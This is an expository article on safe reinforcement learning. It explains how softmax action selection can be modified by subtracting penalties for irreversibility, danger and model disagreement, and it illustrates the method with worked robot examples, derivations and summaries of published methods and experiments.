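# Penalising irreversible and risky actions in softmax policies for safe reinforcement learning

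## How softmax selection works, and why it still picks dangerous actions

A softmax policy chooses actions at random, giving actions with higher scores a higher probability. Programs that learn by trial and error use it because it usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes tries others. This is a problem when one of the other actions can break something. To address this, a designer can lower an action's score before the policy chooses, by an amount that increases with how hard the action is to undo, how much harm it may do, and how much the available predictions of its effects disagree.

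### States, values and costs

Softmax policies are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour from rewards. The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

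A good action may bring reward only much later, so the agent must consider more than the next reward. The action value Q(s,a) is the estimated long-run task reward of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that records harm or rule-breaking. The simplest version is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. If the first failure ends the run, the average total cost over many runs is the probability of failure. If the designer instead included harm in the reward, say as minus 100 for a crash, nobody could tell from a low action value whether the route was slow or deadly.

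### From values to probabilities

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value never finds out whether its estimates of the others are wrong. The crudest fix, known as ε-greedy selection, is to take a uniformly random action a small fraction ε of the time. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* objects that such an agent, when it experiments, is no more likely to try a promising alternative than a hopeless one. Softmax selection ties the chance of each action to its value:

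P(a) = exp(Q(s,a) / τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule is also called Boltzmann selection, after the distribution of the same form in physics, which is why τ is called the temperature. As τ falls towards zero, the rule turns into plain maximisation; as τ grows without limit, every action becomes equally likely, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) give the usual reason for staying between these extremes, which is that a decision-maker wants high value but doesn't want to rely entirely on a single choice.

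Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change them, an example used in the lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023). The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is exp(difference / τ), where τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, an action that scores 2 less than another is chosen about 14% as often, the figure Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives in *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*. The scale of the scores also matters, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

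### A robot with three choices

Suppose a robot has to get past a drop. The direct route has a task value of 10 and a 5% chance of a fall from which the robot cannot recover. A detour has a value of 8 and a 0.1% chance of a fall. Waiting has a value of 6 and no chance of a fall. The task values measure how well each choice serves the errand and do not account for accidents.

Subtracting 10 from every value keeps the numbers small without changing the softmax probabilities. The values become 0, −2 and −4. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 1, 0.1353 and 0.0183, which sum to 1.1537. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probability of choosing that action, and multiplying that probability by the action's fall risk gives its contribution to the total fall risk.

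| Action | Task value | Fall risk | Exponential | Probability | Contribution to fall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 5% | 1.0000 | 86.7% | 4.33% |
| Detour | 8 | 0.1% | 0.1353 | 11.7% | 0.01% |
| Wait | 6 | 0% | 0.0183 | 1.6% | 0% |

The total is about 4.3% per decision, or one fall in every 23 decisions, and nearly all of it comes from the direct route.

It is tempting to blame the randomness and turn the temperature down. Here that makes things worse:

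| Temperature | Direct route | Detour | Wait | Fall risk per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% | 2.0% |

The dangerous action has the highest score, so lowering the softmax temperature makes the robot choose it more often and fall more. Raising the temperature reduces falls only by making the robot's choices more random, and even choosing uniformly at random leaves a 1.7% risk of falling. The underlying problem is that the scores don't account for falling.

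Counting the lost errand doesn't help much either. If a fall wipes out the trip's task value, the direct route is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, the detour 7.99 and waiting still 6. Softmax at temperature 1 then gives a fall risk of 4.0%, barely lower than before. A fall is serious because it can wreck the robot or injure someone underneath, and that harm has to enter the score as a separate quantity.

### Small chances over many draws

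Softmax can pick a dangerous action even when its score is low, because the exponential function is never zero and so every action has a positive probability. Suppose the robot could also jump off the edge, with value 0. At temperature 1 it would jump about once in 25,000 decisions, and at temperature 2 about once in 224. Lowering the temperature does help in this case, and at 0.5 the robot would jump roughly once in 500 million decisions. To reduce the probability to zero, the designer has to block the action outright.

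Whether a risk of one in 25,000 per decision is acceptable depends on how many decisions the robot makes. If an event has probability p at each decision and the decisions are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 63%. At the robot's 4.3% risk per decision, the chance of a fall passes 50% at the sixteenth decision and reaches 98.8% by the hundredth. To limit the chance of any fall over 1,000 decisions to 1%, a designer has to hold the risk at each decision to about 1 in 100,000.

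Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) start from this multiplication in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and have the agent maximise the product, which is the chance of getting through the whole sequence. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so a good round can offset a bad one. A product doesn't allow this, because one factor near zero keeps it near zero whatever the other factors are.

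The formula assumes independence. Softmax draws are independent once the scores are fixed, but the hazards often are not. If the ledge stays either icy or dry for a whole day, falls cluster on the icy days. Averaged over all days, the chance of at least one fall is then lower than the formula gives, but on an icy day it is higher.

### The assumption that the agent can try again

After an ordinary bad draw, the agent loses a little reward and learns something. Most exploration methods assume the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, a condition called ergodicity. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) defines an ergodic Markov chain (a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and no choices) as one that can get from any state to any other and does not become trapped in a cycle. For a decision process, where the agent chooses actions, *Safe Exploration in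 Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that every state be reachable from every other under some suitable policy.

Moldovan and Abbeel criticise authors for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. If ergodicity is assumed, an algorithm can simply favour whatever it has visited least. R-MAX, one of the methods they discuss, gives every poorly known transition a bonus equal to the largest reward available anywhere. If R-MAX controlled the robot at the ledge, the drop would receive this bonus as long as no robot had yet fallen.

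Even a cleverer algorithm could not do without the assumption unless it had some kind of help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. An agent that never tries an unknown action may miss the high reward, but one that does may be stuck with the low reward, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help.

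They also point out that some analyses assume the difficulty away less obviously, by comparing the agent with an ideal policy only on the states the agent itself reached. An agent that walks straight into Hell meets this standard, because every action there is equally good. A guarantee of near-optimal learning can therefore hold even when the agent acts unsafely.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions" and name softmax and ε-greedy selection among those that keep some chance of entering dangerous states. They add that an agent with no outside knowledge must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. To work before the first accident, a penalty must therefore use a model of the environment, earlier data, or guidance from a person.

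### Three grounds for a penalty

An action can deserve a lower score because it is hard to undo, because it may do serious harm, or because the available assessors disagree about what it will do. Real cases usually involve more than one of these properties, but each can occur alone.

An action can be irreversible even when it harms nobody and every prediction of its outcome is the same. For example, a robot that drills a hole shown in the building plan cannot undo it.

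A controller that cuts the power to a whole district for an hour causes serious, foreseeable harm, but the action is reversible because one command restores the supply. Reversibility concerns only whether the agent can return the system to its earlier state, not whether doing so makes up for the hour without power.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to go through an unmarked door. One learned model predicts a storeroom behind it and another predicts a corridor. Both are harmless, and the robot could walk back out of either. The action still loses score for disagreement, because two models that differ about what is behind the door give little reason to trust either one's estimate of the danger there.

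An agent can also misjudge reversibility when its possible models of the world disagree. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent with two equally likely maps of its world. Both maps show a way back from a certain state, but the route passes through a different place on each. Checking each map separately would classify the trip there as reversible. The agent still should not go, because it would not know which route to take back.

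The three-way split is a working division, not an established taxonomy. García and Fernández list many more forms of risk, including the variance of the return (the total discounted reward), visits to error states, loss of ergodicity, unknown states and the judgement of a human overseer. They warn that methods built on different notions of risk produce different "safe" policies, which makes it hard to compare them all on one benchmark. Danger and irreversibility both apply to the robot's direct route. Whether disagreement also applies depends on where the 5% came from.

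### Two places to intervene

Research on these problems is called safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández define it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, during deployment, or both. They divide its methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores.

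In the first branch, the designer replaces expected return with another objective, such as the worst-case return. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ. Maximising expected return selects the first policy, but its return can be as low as 44 + 2γ, while the second always returns 310 + 2γ. Maximising the worst-case return therefore selects the second, which lowers the expected return by only one point. This rule fails when every useful action carries some tiny risk. A robot that followed it would wait forever, because a fall is the worst outcome of both the direct route and the detour. Milder objectives subtract a weighted measure of risk from the return, or maximise the return subject to a limit on expected cost.

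Methods in the second branch keep the objective unchanged and change which actions the agent tries. Some use outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Others use a measure of risk to guide exploration. Of the methods the survey describes, the closest to a penalised softmax is that of Law (2005), who replaced the action value in the Boltzmann formula with a risk-adjusted utility.

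García and Fernández acknowledge that changing the objective and changing the exploration are not cleanly separate approaches, because any change to the objective also changes the exploration. A penalty on the action scores can belong to either. With a fixed weight, it makes risky actions less likely but does not guarantee any particular level of safety. If the designer instead tunes the weight until expected harm stays within a stated limit, subtracting the penalty becomes a way of solving a constrained problem, and the robot's falls can be checked against that limit.

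## Adding the penalty to the action scores

A penalised softmax policy subtracts a charge for irreversibility, danger and disagreement from each action's value, then applies the usual softmax formula to what is left. The action score becomes

S(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ₁·I(s,a) − λ₂·R(s,a) − λ₃·D(s,a)

and the policy chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(S(s,a) / τ) / Σ_b exp(S(s,b) / τ)

I is irreversibility, one minus the probability that the agent can return to the earlier state within a stated number of steps. R is a measure of danger, such as the probability of failure after the action. D is the spread between several assessors' predictions for the action. Each λ is a penalty weight, the amount of task value subtracted for each unit of the measure. A weight of 100 on fall risk means the designer will give up one unit of task value to avoid one percentage point of risk.

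Take the robot at the drop again, with weights of 40, 60 and 50, and suppose the assessors' predictions of the fall risk on the direct route have a standard deviation of 0.03. At temperature 1:

| Action | Task value | Irreversibility | Fall risk | Disagreement | Total penalty | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.1% |
| Detour | 8 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 86.1% |
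| Wait | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 12.9% |

The fall risk drops from 4.3% to 0.14% per decision, or about one fall in 720 decisions, and the average task value drops from 9.7 to 7.8. Most of the remaining risk comes from the detour, because the robot takes it so often. A fall is also this robot's only irreversible outcome, so the weights of 40 and 60 act as a single weight of 100 on falling. A designer who chose the two weights separately could penalise the same accident twice without noticing.

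### Deriving the rule

There are other ways to make a risky action rarer, such as multiplying its probability by one minus its risk. Subtracting inside the exponential has a better justification, because it solves an optimisation problem that a designer might actually want solved. The designer wants high expected value, a low expected penalty and some randomness. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and log n when it chooses uniformly among n actions. In a single state the problem is to maximise

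Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − Σ_a π(a) [λ₁I(a) + λ₂R(a) + λ₃D(a)] + τH(π)

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The first two sums use the same probabilities, so they merge into Σ_a π(a) S(a). To enforce the condition on the probabilities, add a term μ(1 − Σ_a π(a)), where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that takes whatever value makes the condition hold. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

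S(a) − τ log π(a) − τ − μ = 0

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = exp(S(a) / τ) · exp(−1 − μ/τ)

The second factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to one, it must equal 1 / Σ_b exp(S(b)/τ), and the result is the penalised softmax.

*S²AC* (2024) uses a Lagrange multiplier in the same way to derive the softmax policy for long-run reward. The appendix of *Beyond Imitation* (2025) sets up the one-state problem and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximiser. The derivation also shows why no finite penalty reduces an action's probability to zero. As π(a) approaches zero, −τ log π(a) grows without limit, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an action that has none always improves the objective.

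In the robot's case, the average score is 7.61 and the entropy is 0.44, for a total of 8.05. Always taking the detour would give 7.9. The best attainable total is τ log Σ_b exp(S(b)/τ). *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) describes this quantity as a soft maximum, because at temperature 1 it lies between the highest score and the highest score plus log n.

### Starting from a policy that already exists

The entropy term pulls the policy towards choosing uniformly at random, which is a strange target if the designer already has a policy that does the job. The alternative is to penalise departures from that reference policy, π₀. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is zero when the two policies agree. With this in place of the entropy, the same derivation gives

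P(a) = π₀(a) exp(S(a) / τ) / Σ_b π₀(b) exp(S(b) / τ)

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses this one-step problem. If the reference policy π₀ is uniform, it cancels and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the reference policy never takes some action, the new policy never takes it either, however high the action's score.

When the reference policy already performs the task well, Q is unnecessary and the score can consist of penalties alone. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* with a trained neural network that outputs one number per action, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Their method subtracts λ times each action's predicted cost from its logit, which is the same as multiplying the action's original probability by exp(−λ · cost) and rescaling.

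The formula also arises in constrained problems, where the designer sets a limit on harm instead of a penalty weight. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy with the highest expected reward, subject to limits on expected cost and on divergence from the previous policy. They prove that the solution is the previous policy multiplied by exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η) and normalised, where Q_r is the long-run reward, Q_c is the long-run cost and η acts as the temperature. Solving a second, convex problem gives λ and η. The proof assumes that at least one policy close to the previous one meets the cost limit. A neural network then learns to imitate the resulting probabilities and serves as the previous policy in the next round.

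### The effect on the odds

The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of taking any other action. Under softmax, the odds of action a equal exp(S(a)/τ) / Σ_{b≠a} exp(S(b)/τ). Subtracting a penalty of λ·risk from S(a) multiplies the numerator by exp(−λ·risk/τ) and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the odds are multiplied by the same factor, regardless of the number of other actions or their scores.

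The robot's direct route starts with odds of 6.5 to 1. A penalty of 5 on that route alone, at temperature 1, multiplies the odds by 0.0067, which leaves a probability of 4.2%. How far the probability itself moves depends on where it started:

| Penalty divided by temperature | Odds multiplied by | From 50% to | From 99.9% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 27% | 99.7% |
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 9% | 99.0% |
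| 4.6 | 0.01 | 1% | 91% |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 50% |

A penalty must be very large to suppress an action that the unpenalised policy almost always takes, or to suppress many dangerous actions at once. Suppose 1,000 dangerous actions each have the same value as the only safe one. A penalty that cuts each one's odds against the safe action by a factor of 1,000 still leaves a 50% chance that the policy picks a dangerous action.

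The penalty's effect also depends on the temperature. A penalty of 5 multiplies the odds by 0.0067 at temperature 1 but only by 0.61 at temperature 10. If training starts at a high temperature to encourage exploration and the temperature is lowered later, protection is weakest at the beginning, when the agent has learned the least. Raising the penalty weights in proportion to the temperature keeps the multiplier fixed.

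When every action carries a penalty, only the differences between penalties affect the policy. They multiply the ratio of two actions' probabilities by exp(−λ(risk_a − risk_b)/τ). If all the available actions are equally risky, the penalties cancel and do not change the policy. Kwon and colleagues prove that as λ rises, the policy's expected predicted cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across its actions (divided by τ in this notation). Raising λ therefore never increases the expected value of the measure it applies to, as long as the state, the history and the predictions stay fixed.

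Raising the weight on one penalty can, however, raise the expected value of a different measure. Suppose a controller has to choose between drilling a hole, which is irreversible, and cutting a district's power, which is harmful. If the two actions have equal scores, it picks each half the time. Raising the irreversibility penalty on drilling by 2 at temperature 1 makes it cut the power 88% of the time. The three weights therefore have to be set together.

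### Penalising the score or the reward

The designer could instead subtract the penalty from the reward, so that the agent receives r − λc at each step, where c is the cost, and then train the agent as usual. For any fixed policy and a shared discount factor, the long-run value of r − λc is exactly Q_r − λQ_c, so in theory the two approaches can give identical scores. In practice, they differ in what the agent stores and in how far into the future the penalty counts costs.

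Suppose a robot can choose between a path to a ledge, with a task value of 10, and a path that avoids the ledge, with a task value of 8. On the ledge, every possible action has a 5% chance of a fall. If the score penalty covers only immediate risk, choosing the ledge path adds no penalty, because the robot can't fall on that step. Once it is on the ledge, every action has the same penalty, so the penalty cancels out. The penalty therefore has no effect, and at temperature 1 the robot chooses the ledge path 88% of the time. If the penalty is in the reward instead, learning carries the expected penalty for a fall back to the choice of path. A score penalty can do this only if R comes from a risk critic, a learned function that predicts future penalties or the probability of failure after an action. With such a critic and a weight of 100, the ledge path scores 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5 and the other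 path scores 8, so the robot chooses the ledge path 5% of the time.

The standard algorithm Q-learning updates each action value as if the agent will take the highest-valued action next, but a score penalty can make the agent avoid that action. For example, a tunnel's only attraction might be a profitable but dangerous jump at the far end. Q-learning gives the tunnel entrance a high value because of the jump, but the penalty stops the agent from jumping, so the agent may keep walking into the tunnel and gain nothing. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, avoids this problem because it updates from the action the agent actually takes next, so the entrance loses value when the agent turns back. Putting the penalty in the reward also avoids the problem, because it lowers the learned value of the jump.

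The main advantage of the score penalty is that it keeps the task value and the risk as separate numbers. A change to λ takes effect at the next decision, whereas a new weight in the reward requires learning the values again. If R is a long-run estimate, however, it needs to be updated after a large change in λ, because the risk critic learned it under the old behaviour and the agent will now act differently in later steps.

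Separate estimates of reward and risk can also use different discount factors. *Bresa* (2025), a method for robots that work in contact with objects, gives its risk critic its own discount factor because risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does. With a factor of 0.99, an event 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight, and with 0.9 it keeps 12%. A combined reward has to use one factor for both. *Bresa* uses the critic to switch to a recovery policy when the risk passes a threshold rather than to penalise action scores, but the argument for separate discounting also applies to score penalties. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) instead builds a risk term into the loss that trains the action values, which avoids the overhead of a separate cost network.

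If somebody removes the score penalty, the robot immediately goes back to taking the direct route 86.7% of the time, because that route still has its value of 10. An agent trained on a penalised reward stays cautious until it has relearned its values. This difference makes the score penalty easier to audit and adjust, but it also means a software fault that drops the penalty term restores all of the danger.

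Softmax also matters because some other selection rules limit how far a score penalty can lower an action's probability. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects actions by the risk-adjusted value Q − βU, where U is a risk term, and argues that the agent visits risky states less as β grows. But it uses ε-greedy selection, which ignores the scores when it chooses at random. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, the worst action still has a 2.5% chance of being chosen, however large β becomes.

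### Law's risk-directed exploration

Law's (2005) McGill University master's thesis, *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, is an early direct treatment of a risk term in the softmax. Law wanted an agent that avoids fatal states while it is still learning. Earlier methods mostly did this by distorting the action values. She argues that this loses the true long-run utility, that an action can be fatal in the short term but valuable in the long term, so the agent needs both quantities, and that updating values on a conservative criterion can make the policy far too pessimistic. In an extreme case she reviews, Gaskett tested a worst-case version of Q-learning on a grid with a cliff. The agent learned to jump off at the start square, because under the worst-case values it would fall anyway and each step before the fall added to the penalty.

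Her risk measure, adapted from work by Yang and Qiu, has two parts:

Risk(s,a) = w · H_a(s) − (1 − w) · E[R] / max|E[R]|

H_a(s) is the entropy of the action's possible outcomes, so unpredictable actions count as riskier. E[R] is the expected immediate reward, divided by the largest absolute value among the available actions. The weight w (she writes λ) balances the two. The policy then applies the softmax to a risk-adjusted utility,

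U(s,a) = p · (1 − Risk(s,a)) + (1 − p) · Q(s,a)

where p runs from 0, which is the plain Boltzmann rule, to 1, which ignores the task value. The risk comes from a model of the environment that the agent either has from the start or learns as it goes. In the experiments Law used a two-step version, which adds the expected entropy and reward of the following step, so that the agent also avoids squares where one slip would put it over the edge.

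The entropy term can make a harmless action score as riskier than a dangerous one. With w at 0.5, an action that certainly leads off a cliff has zero entropy and a risk of 0.5, while an action that lands on any of four safe squares with equal probability has a risk of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Law tested the entropy and expected-reward terms separately on a grid with a slippery region. With entropy alone, the learned path stayed far from the slippery squares. With expected reward alone, it passed much closer to them, and the plain Boltzmann policy went straight through them.

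The main experiments used two 20-by-20 grids, one with a cliff close to the agent's route and one with the cliffs far away. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, falling gave −1, and every other step gave 0. A move went as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to a neighbouring square with probability 0.2. The temperature was 0.05 and w was 0.5. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each.

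When the agent had an accurate model from the start, intermediate values of p did best, and they scored higher than the plain rule from the first episodes. At p = 1 the agent had no reason to go anywhere, so it wandered near the close cliff for 35,000 to 40,000 steps per episode. It still fell in about 70% of the episodes, because it could slip off at every step near the edge.

Results were weaker when the agent had to learn the model, and it needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. The method still beat plain Boltzmann selection with the far-away cliffs, but near the cliff, the policy learned with Sarsa could be worse than the one learned with plain Boltzmann selection. With Q-learning, the method kept its advantage in both training and testing. In Law's comparison with two exploration methods that favour states visited rarely or not recently, p = 0.6 scored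 higher than both except near the cliff with a learned model. The experiments used small simulated grids and one temperature, so they support the idea more than any particular setting.

In Law's formula, the safety term 1 − Risk can be positive even for a risky action, so it can raise the utility of good and bad actions alike. She observed that the policy then chooses bad actions more often than it should. When she plotted the choice between two equally risky actions, she found that the policy distinguished less between a good value and a bad one as p increased.

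The softmax formula allows a more exact diagnosis. A bonus that is the same for both actions cancels, so it cannot be what helps the bad one. The damage comes from the factor (1 − p) in front of Q, which shrinks the gap between their values. Rearranging the utility gives the general penalised rule with a penalty weight of p/(1 − p) and a temperature of τ/(1 − p):

| p | Implied penalty weight | Implied temperature |
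|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 |

Increasing p in Law's rule makes the policy more cautious but also more random, because it reduces the weight on Q. If two actions are equally risky and their values differ by 0.2, then at temperature 0.05 the plain softmax rule picks the worse one 1.8% of the time, while Law's rule with p = 0.6 picks it 17% of the time. Her comparisons across p therefore vary both caution and randomness. Keeping Q at full weight and subtracting λ·Risk avoids this, because increasing λ then never makes an action more likely relative to one that has a higher value and is no riskier.

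Law suggested bending the utility curve instead, along the lines of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat gains and losses differently. She also acknowledged that no such repair would help if the cliff lies between the agent and its goal, because a sufficiently cautious agent would stay on the safe side until it ran out of resources.

### Penalising the logits of a trained network

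Kwon and colleagues tested direct penalties more recently, on policies that adapt to a new task from their interaction history without changing the network's parameters. Their method, A-Lag, adds a small output to the network that predicts the immediate cost of each action. λ stays at zero during training. At deployment it starts at zero and rises after any episode whose cost exceeds the budget. If λ returns to zero, the agent follows the original policy again.

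A-Lag was tested on five simulated tasks: a grid world with a hidden goal, two navigation tasks and two running robots with a hidden speed limit. Its average cost was lower in all five than that of a similar network with no penalty mechanism. Its final return was also lower in four of them, by about 18% for Ant, the four-legged runner, and by 5% to 7% in the other three.

That comparison slightly overstates the penalty's effect because the two networks were trained separately. Setting λ to zero in the same network gives a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the penalty reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five tasks and the average cost in four. In the Ant task, the share of episodes over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4% while the average overrun across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so violations were less frequent but larger on average.

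The authors warn that the cost output predicts only the next step, so it is vulnerable to the ledge problem. They contrast their method with latent Q-barrier shielding, another 2026 method that also reweights a frozen policy's actions but uses predicted future cost.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor torque can take infinitely many values, so the sum in the softmax becomes an integral, which can still be solved exactly in some cases. Kwon and colleagues show that if the policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) and the penalty is quadratic in the action, the penalised policy is also Gaussian. For example, if the policy draws a speed from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, a penalty of half the squared speed changes the mean to 1 and the variance to 0.5. The penalised policy can still choose any speed, including dangerous ones.

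Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, consider a penalty that excludes unsafe actions. At each step, their controller plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem with safety constraints. They make the controller random by taking a softmax over the planned cost plus a logarithmic barrier, −κ log(margin), where the margin is the distance to the edge of a constraint and κ sets the barrier's strength. In the softmax's exponential, the barrier multiplies the density of an action by margin^κ. With κ = 1, halving the margin halves the density, which reaches zero at the edge. Actions beyond the edge get an infinite cost, which blocks them.

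Sampling from this distribution can take a lot of computation. The general-purpose technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes random moves and accepts or rejects each one by comparing densities, so sampling one action takes many evaluations. For a controller that plans ahead, each evaluation means solving an optimisation problem, although much less computation is needed when the constraints concern only the immediate action. Gros and Zanon prefer another method, in which the controller adds a random term to the planning cost and solves the constrained problem once. The solution always satisfies the constraints, but many values of the random term put it on the boundary of the safe set, so the probability concentrates there. They use a smoothed version of the problem, again with a barrier, to spread the probability back into the interior.

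## Measuring how irreversible an action is

The penalised score needs a number between 0 and 1 for how hard each action is to undo. The definition that fits it best comes from Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*. They define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s, within K steps, as the best chance that any policy has of getting back to s in that time:

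φ_K(s,a) = max_π P(the agent is in s again at one of the steps t+1, …, t+K, given that it took a in s at step t)

Irreversibility is I(s,a) = 1 − φ_K(s,a). Removing the limit K gives φ(s,a), the best chance of ever returning. Grinsztajn and colleagues call an action reversible only if φ = 1 and irreversible only if φ = 0. In a deterministic environment, φ_K is always 0 or 1, because a route back within K steps either exists or doesn't.

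### How the time limit and the policy change the answer

Suppose a robot can leave a room by a slippery ramp or through a hatch. Each attempt to climb back up the ramp takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.2. The hatch locks behind the robot, and the other route back takes five steps and has a 5% chance of being permanently blocked. Leaving uses one of the K steps, so the ramp's reversibility is 1 − 0.8^(K−1), while the hatch's is 0 for K up to 5 and 0.95 for larger K.

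| K | Ramp | Hatch | Easier to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 | Ramp |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | Hatch |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.95 | Hatch |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Ramp |
| No limit | 1 | 0.95 | Ramp |

The verdict changes twice as K varies. With the penalty weight of 40 used earlier, moving from K = 5 to K = 6 cuts the hatch's penalty from 40 to 2. The right K can't be derived mathematically and has to be based on the situation, for example on how long the battery lasts or how long someone can wait for the robot. Setting no limit is also a substantive choice, because it gives a return that takes a year full credit.

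How reversible an action is also depends on which policy tries to undo it. Grinsztajn and colleagues define a second version, φ_π,K, for the policy π that the agent follows. Suppose a door opens again when the robot presses a button, and its current policy presses the button on 1% of steps. The best policy would get the robot back almost at once, but the current one has only a 9.6% chance of opening the door within ten steps. The best-policy figure is the relevant one if an operator or a separate recovery controller will take over after a mistake. If the robot will be left to itself, the current-policy figure is closer to what will happen.

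### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Calculating φ exactly takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which, as Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains, an agent in standard reinforcement learning doesn't have. Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from the order in which things happen. In recordings of a kitchen, smashed plates always come after whole ones, while open and closed cupboards turn up in either order. A program can learn this difference without anybody labelling the plates:

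1. Record the agent's runs and draw two observations from the same run, no more than w steps apart.
2. Shuffle the two and keep a note of their true order.
3. Pass each observation through the same neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers.
4. Join the two lists and pass them through another network, which outputs the probability that one observation came before the other.
5. Adjust both networks to make the true order more probable, and repeat with new pairs.

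If the trained classifier is confident about the order of two observations, the method treats the change from the earlier to the later as hard to reverse. To score an action, it takes the states s′ that the action can lead to and averages the probability that s comes after s′. Grinsztajn and colleagues call this average the empirical reversibility, φ̄_π(s,a), and they prove that

φ̄_π(s,a) ≥ φ_π(s,a) / 2

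A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the robot starts in s, takes the action and lands in s′. It then returns to s once, with probability p, or never returns. If it returns, the run is s, s′, s, and s comes second in half of the pairs made of one s and one s′. If it doesn't return, s never comes second. Averaged over both cases, s comes second in a random pair with probability p/2.

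An action that scores 0.05 has at most a 10% chance of being undone under the policy that produced the data, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the action is likely to be undone. Suppose every run starts in s′, 10% of runs go on to s, and the agent hardly ever takes the action that leads from s back to s′. In nearly every run that contains both states, s comes second, so the action scores close to 1, even though the true chance of returning from s′ to s is 10%.

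The factor of one half also matters when the score goes into a softmax. If 1 − φ̄ is the irreversibility measure, reversible and irreversible actions typically score only 0.5 apart, so a penalty weight of 40 acts like a weight of 20. Using 1 − 2φ̄, with negative values set to zero, restores the scale. By the bound, this measure never exceeds the true irreversibility under the policy, apart from errors in the classifier.

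### Why the policy has to be random enough

The bound applies to the policy that produced the data, but a designer usually wants to know whether any policy could undo the action. If the agent walks from the kitchen to the hall but never back, the classifier will learn that the hall comes later and treat the move as irreversible, even though the agent could return.

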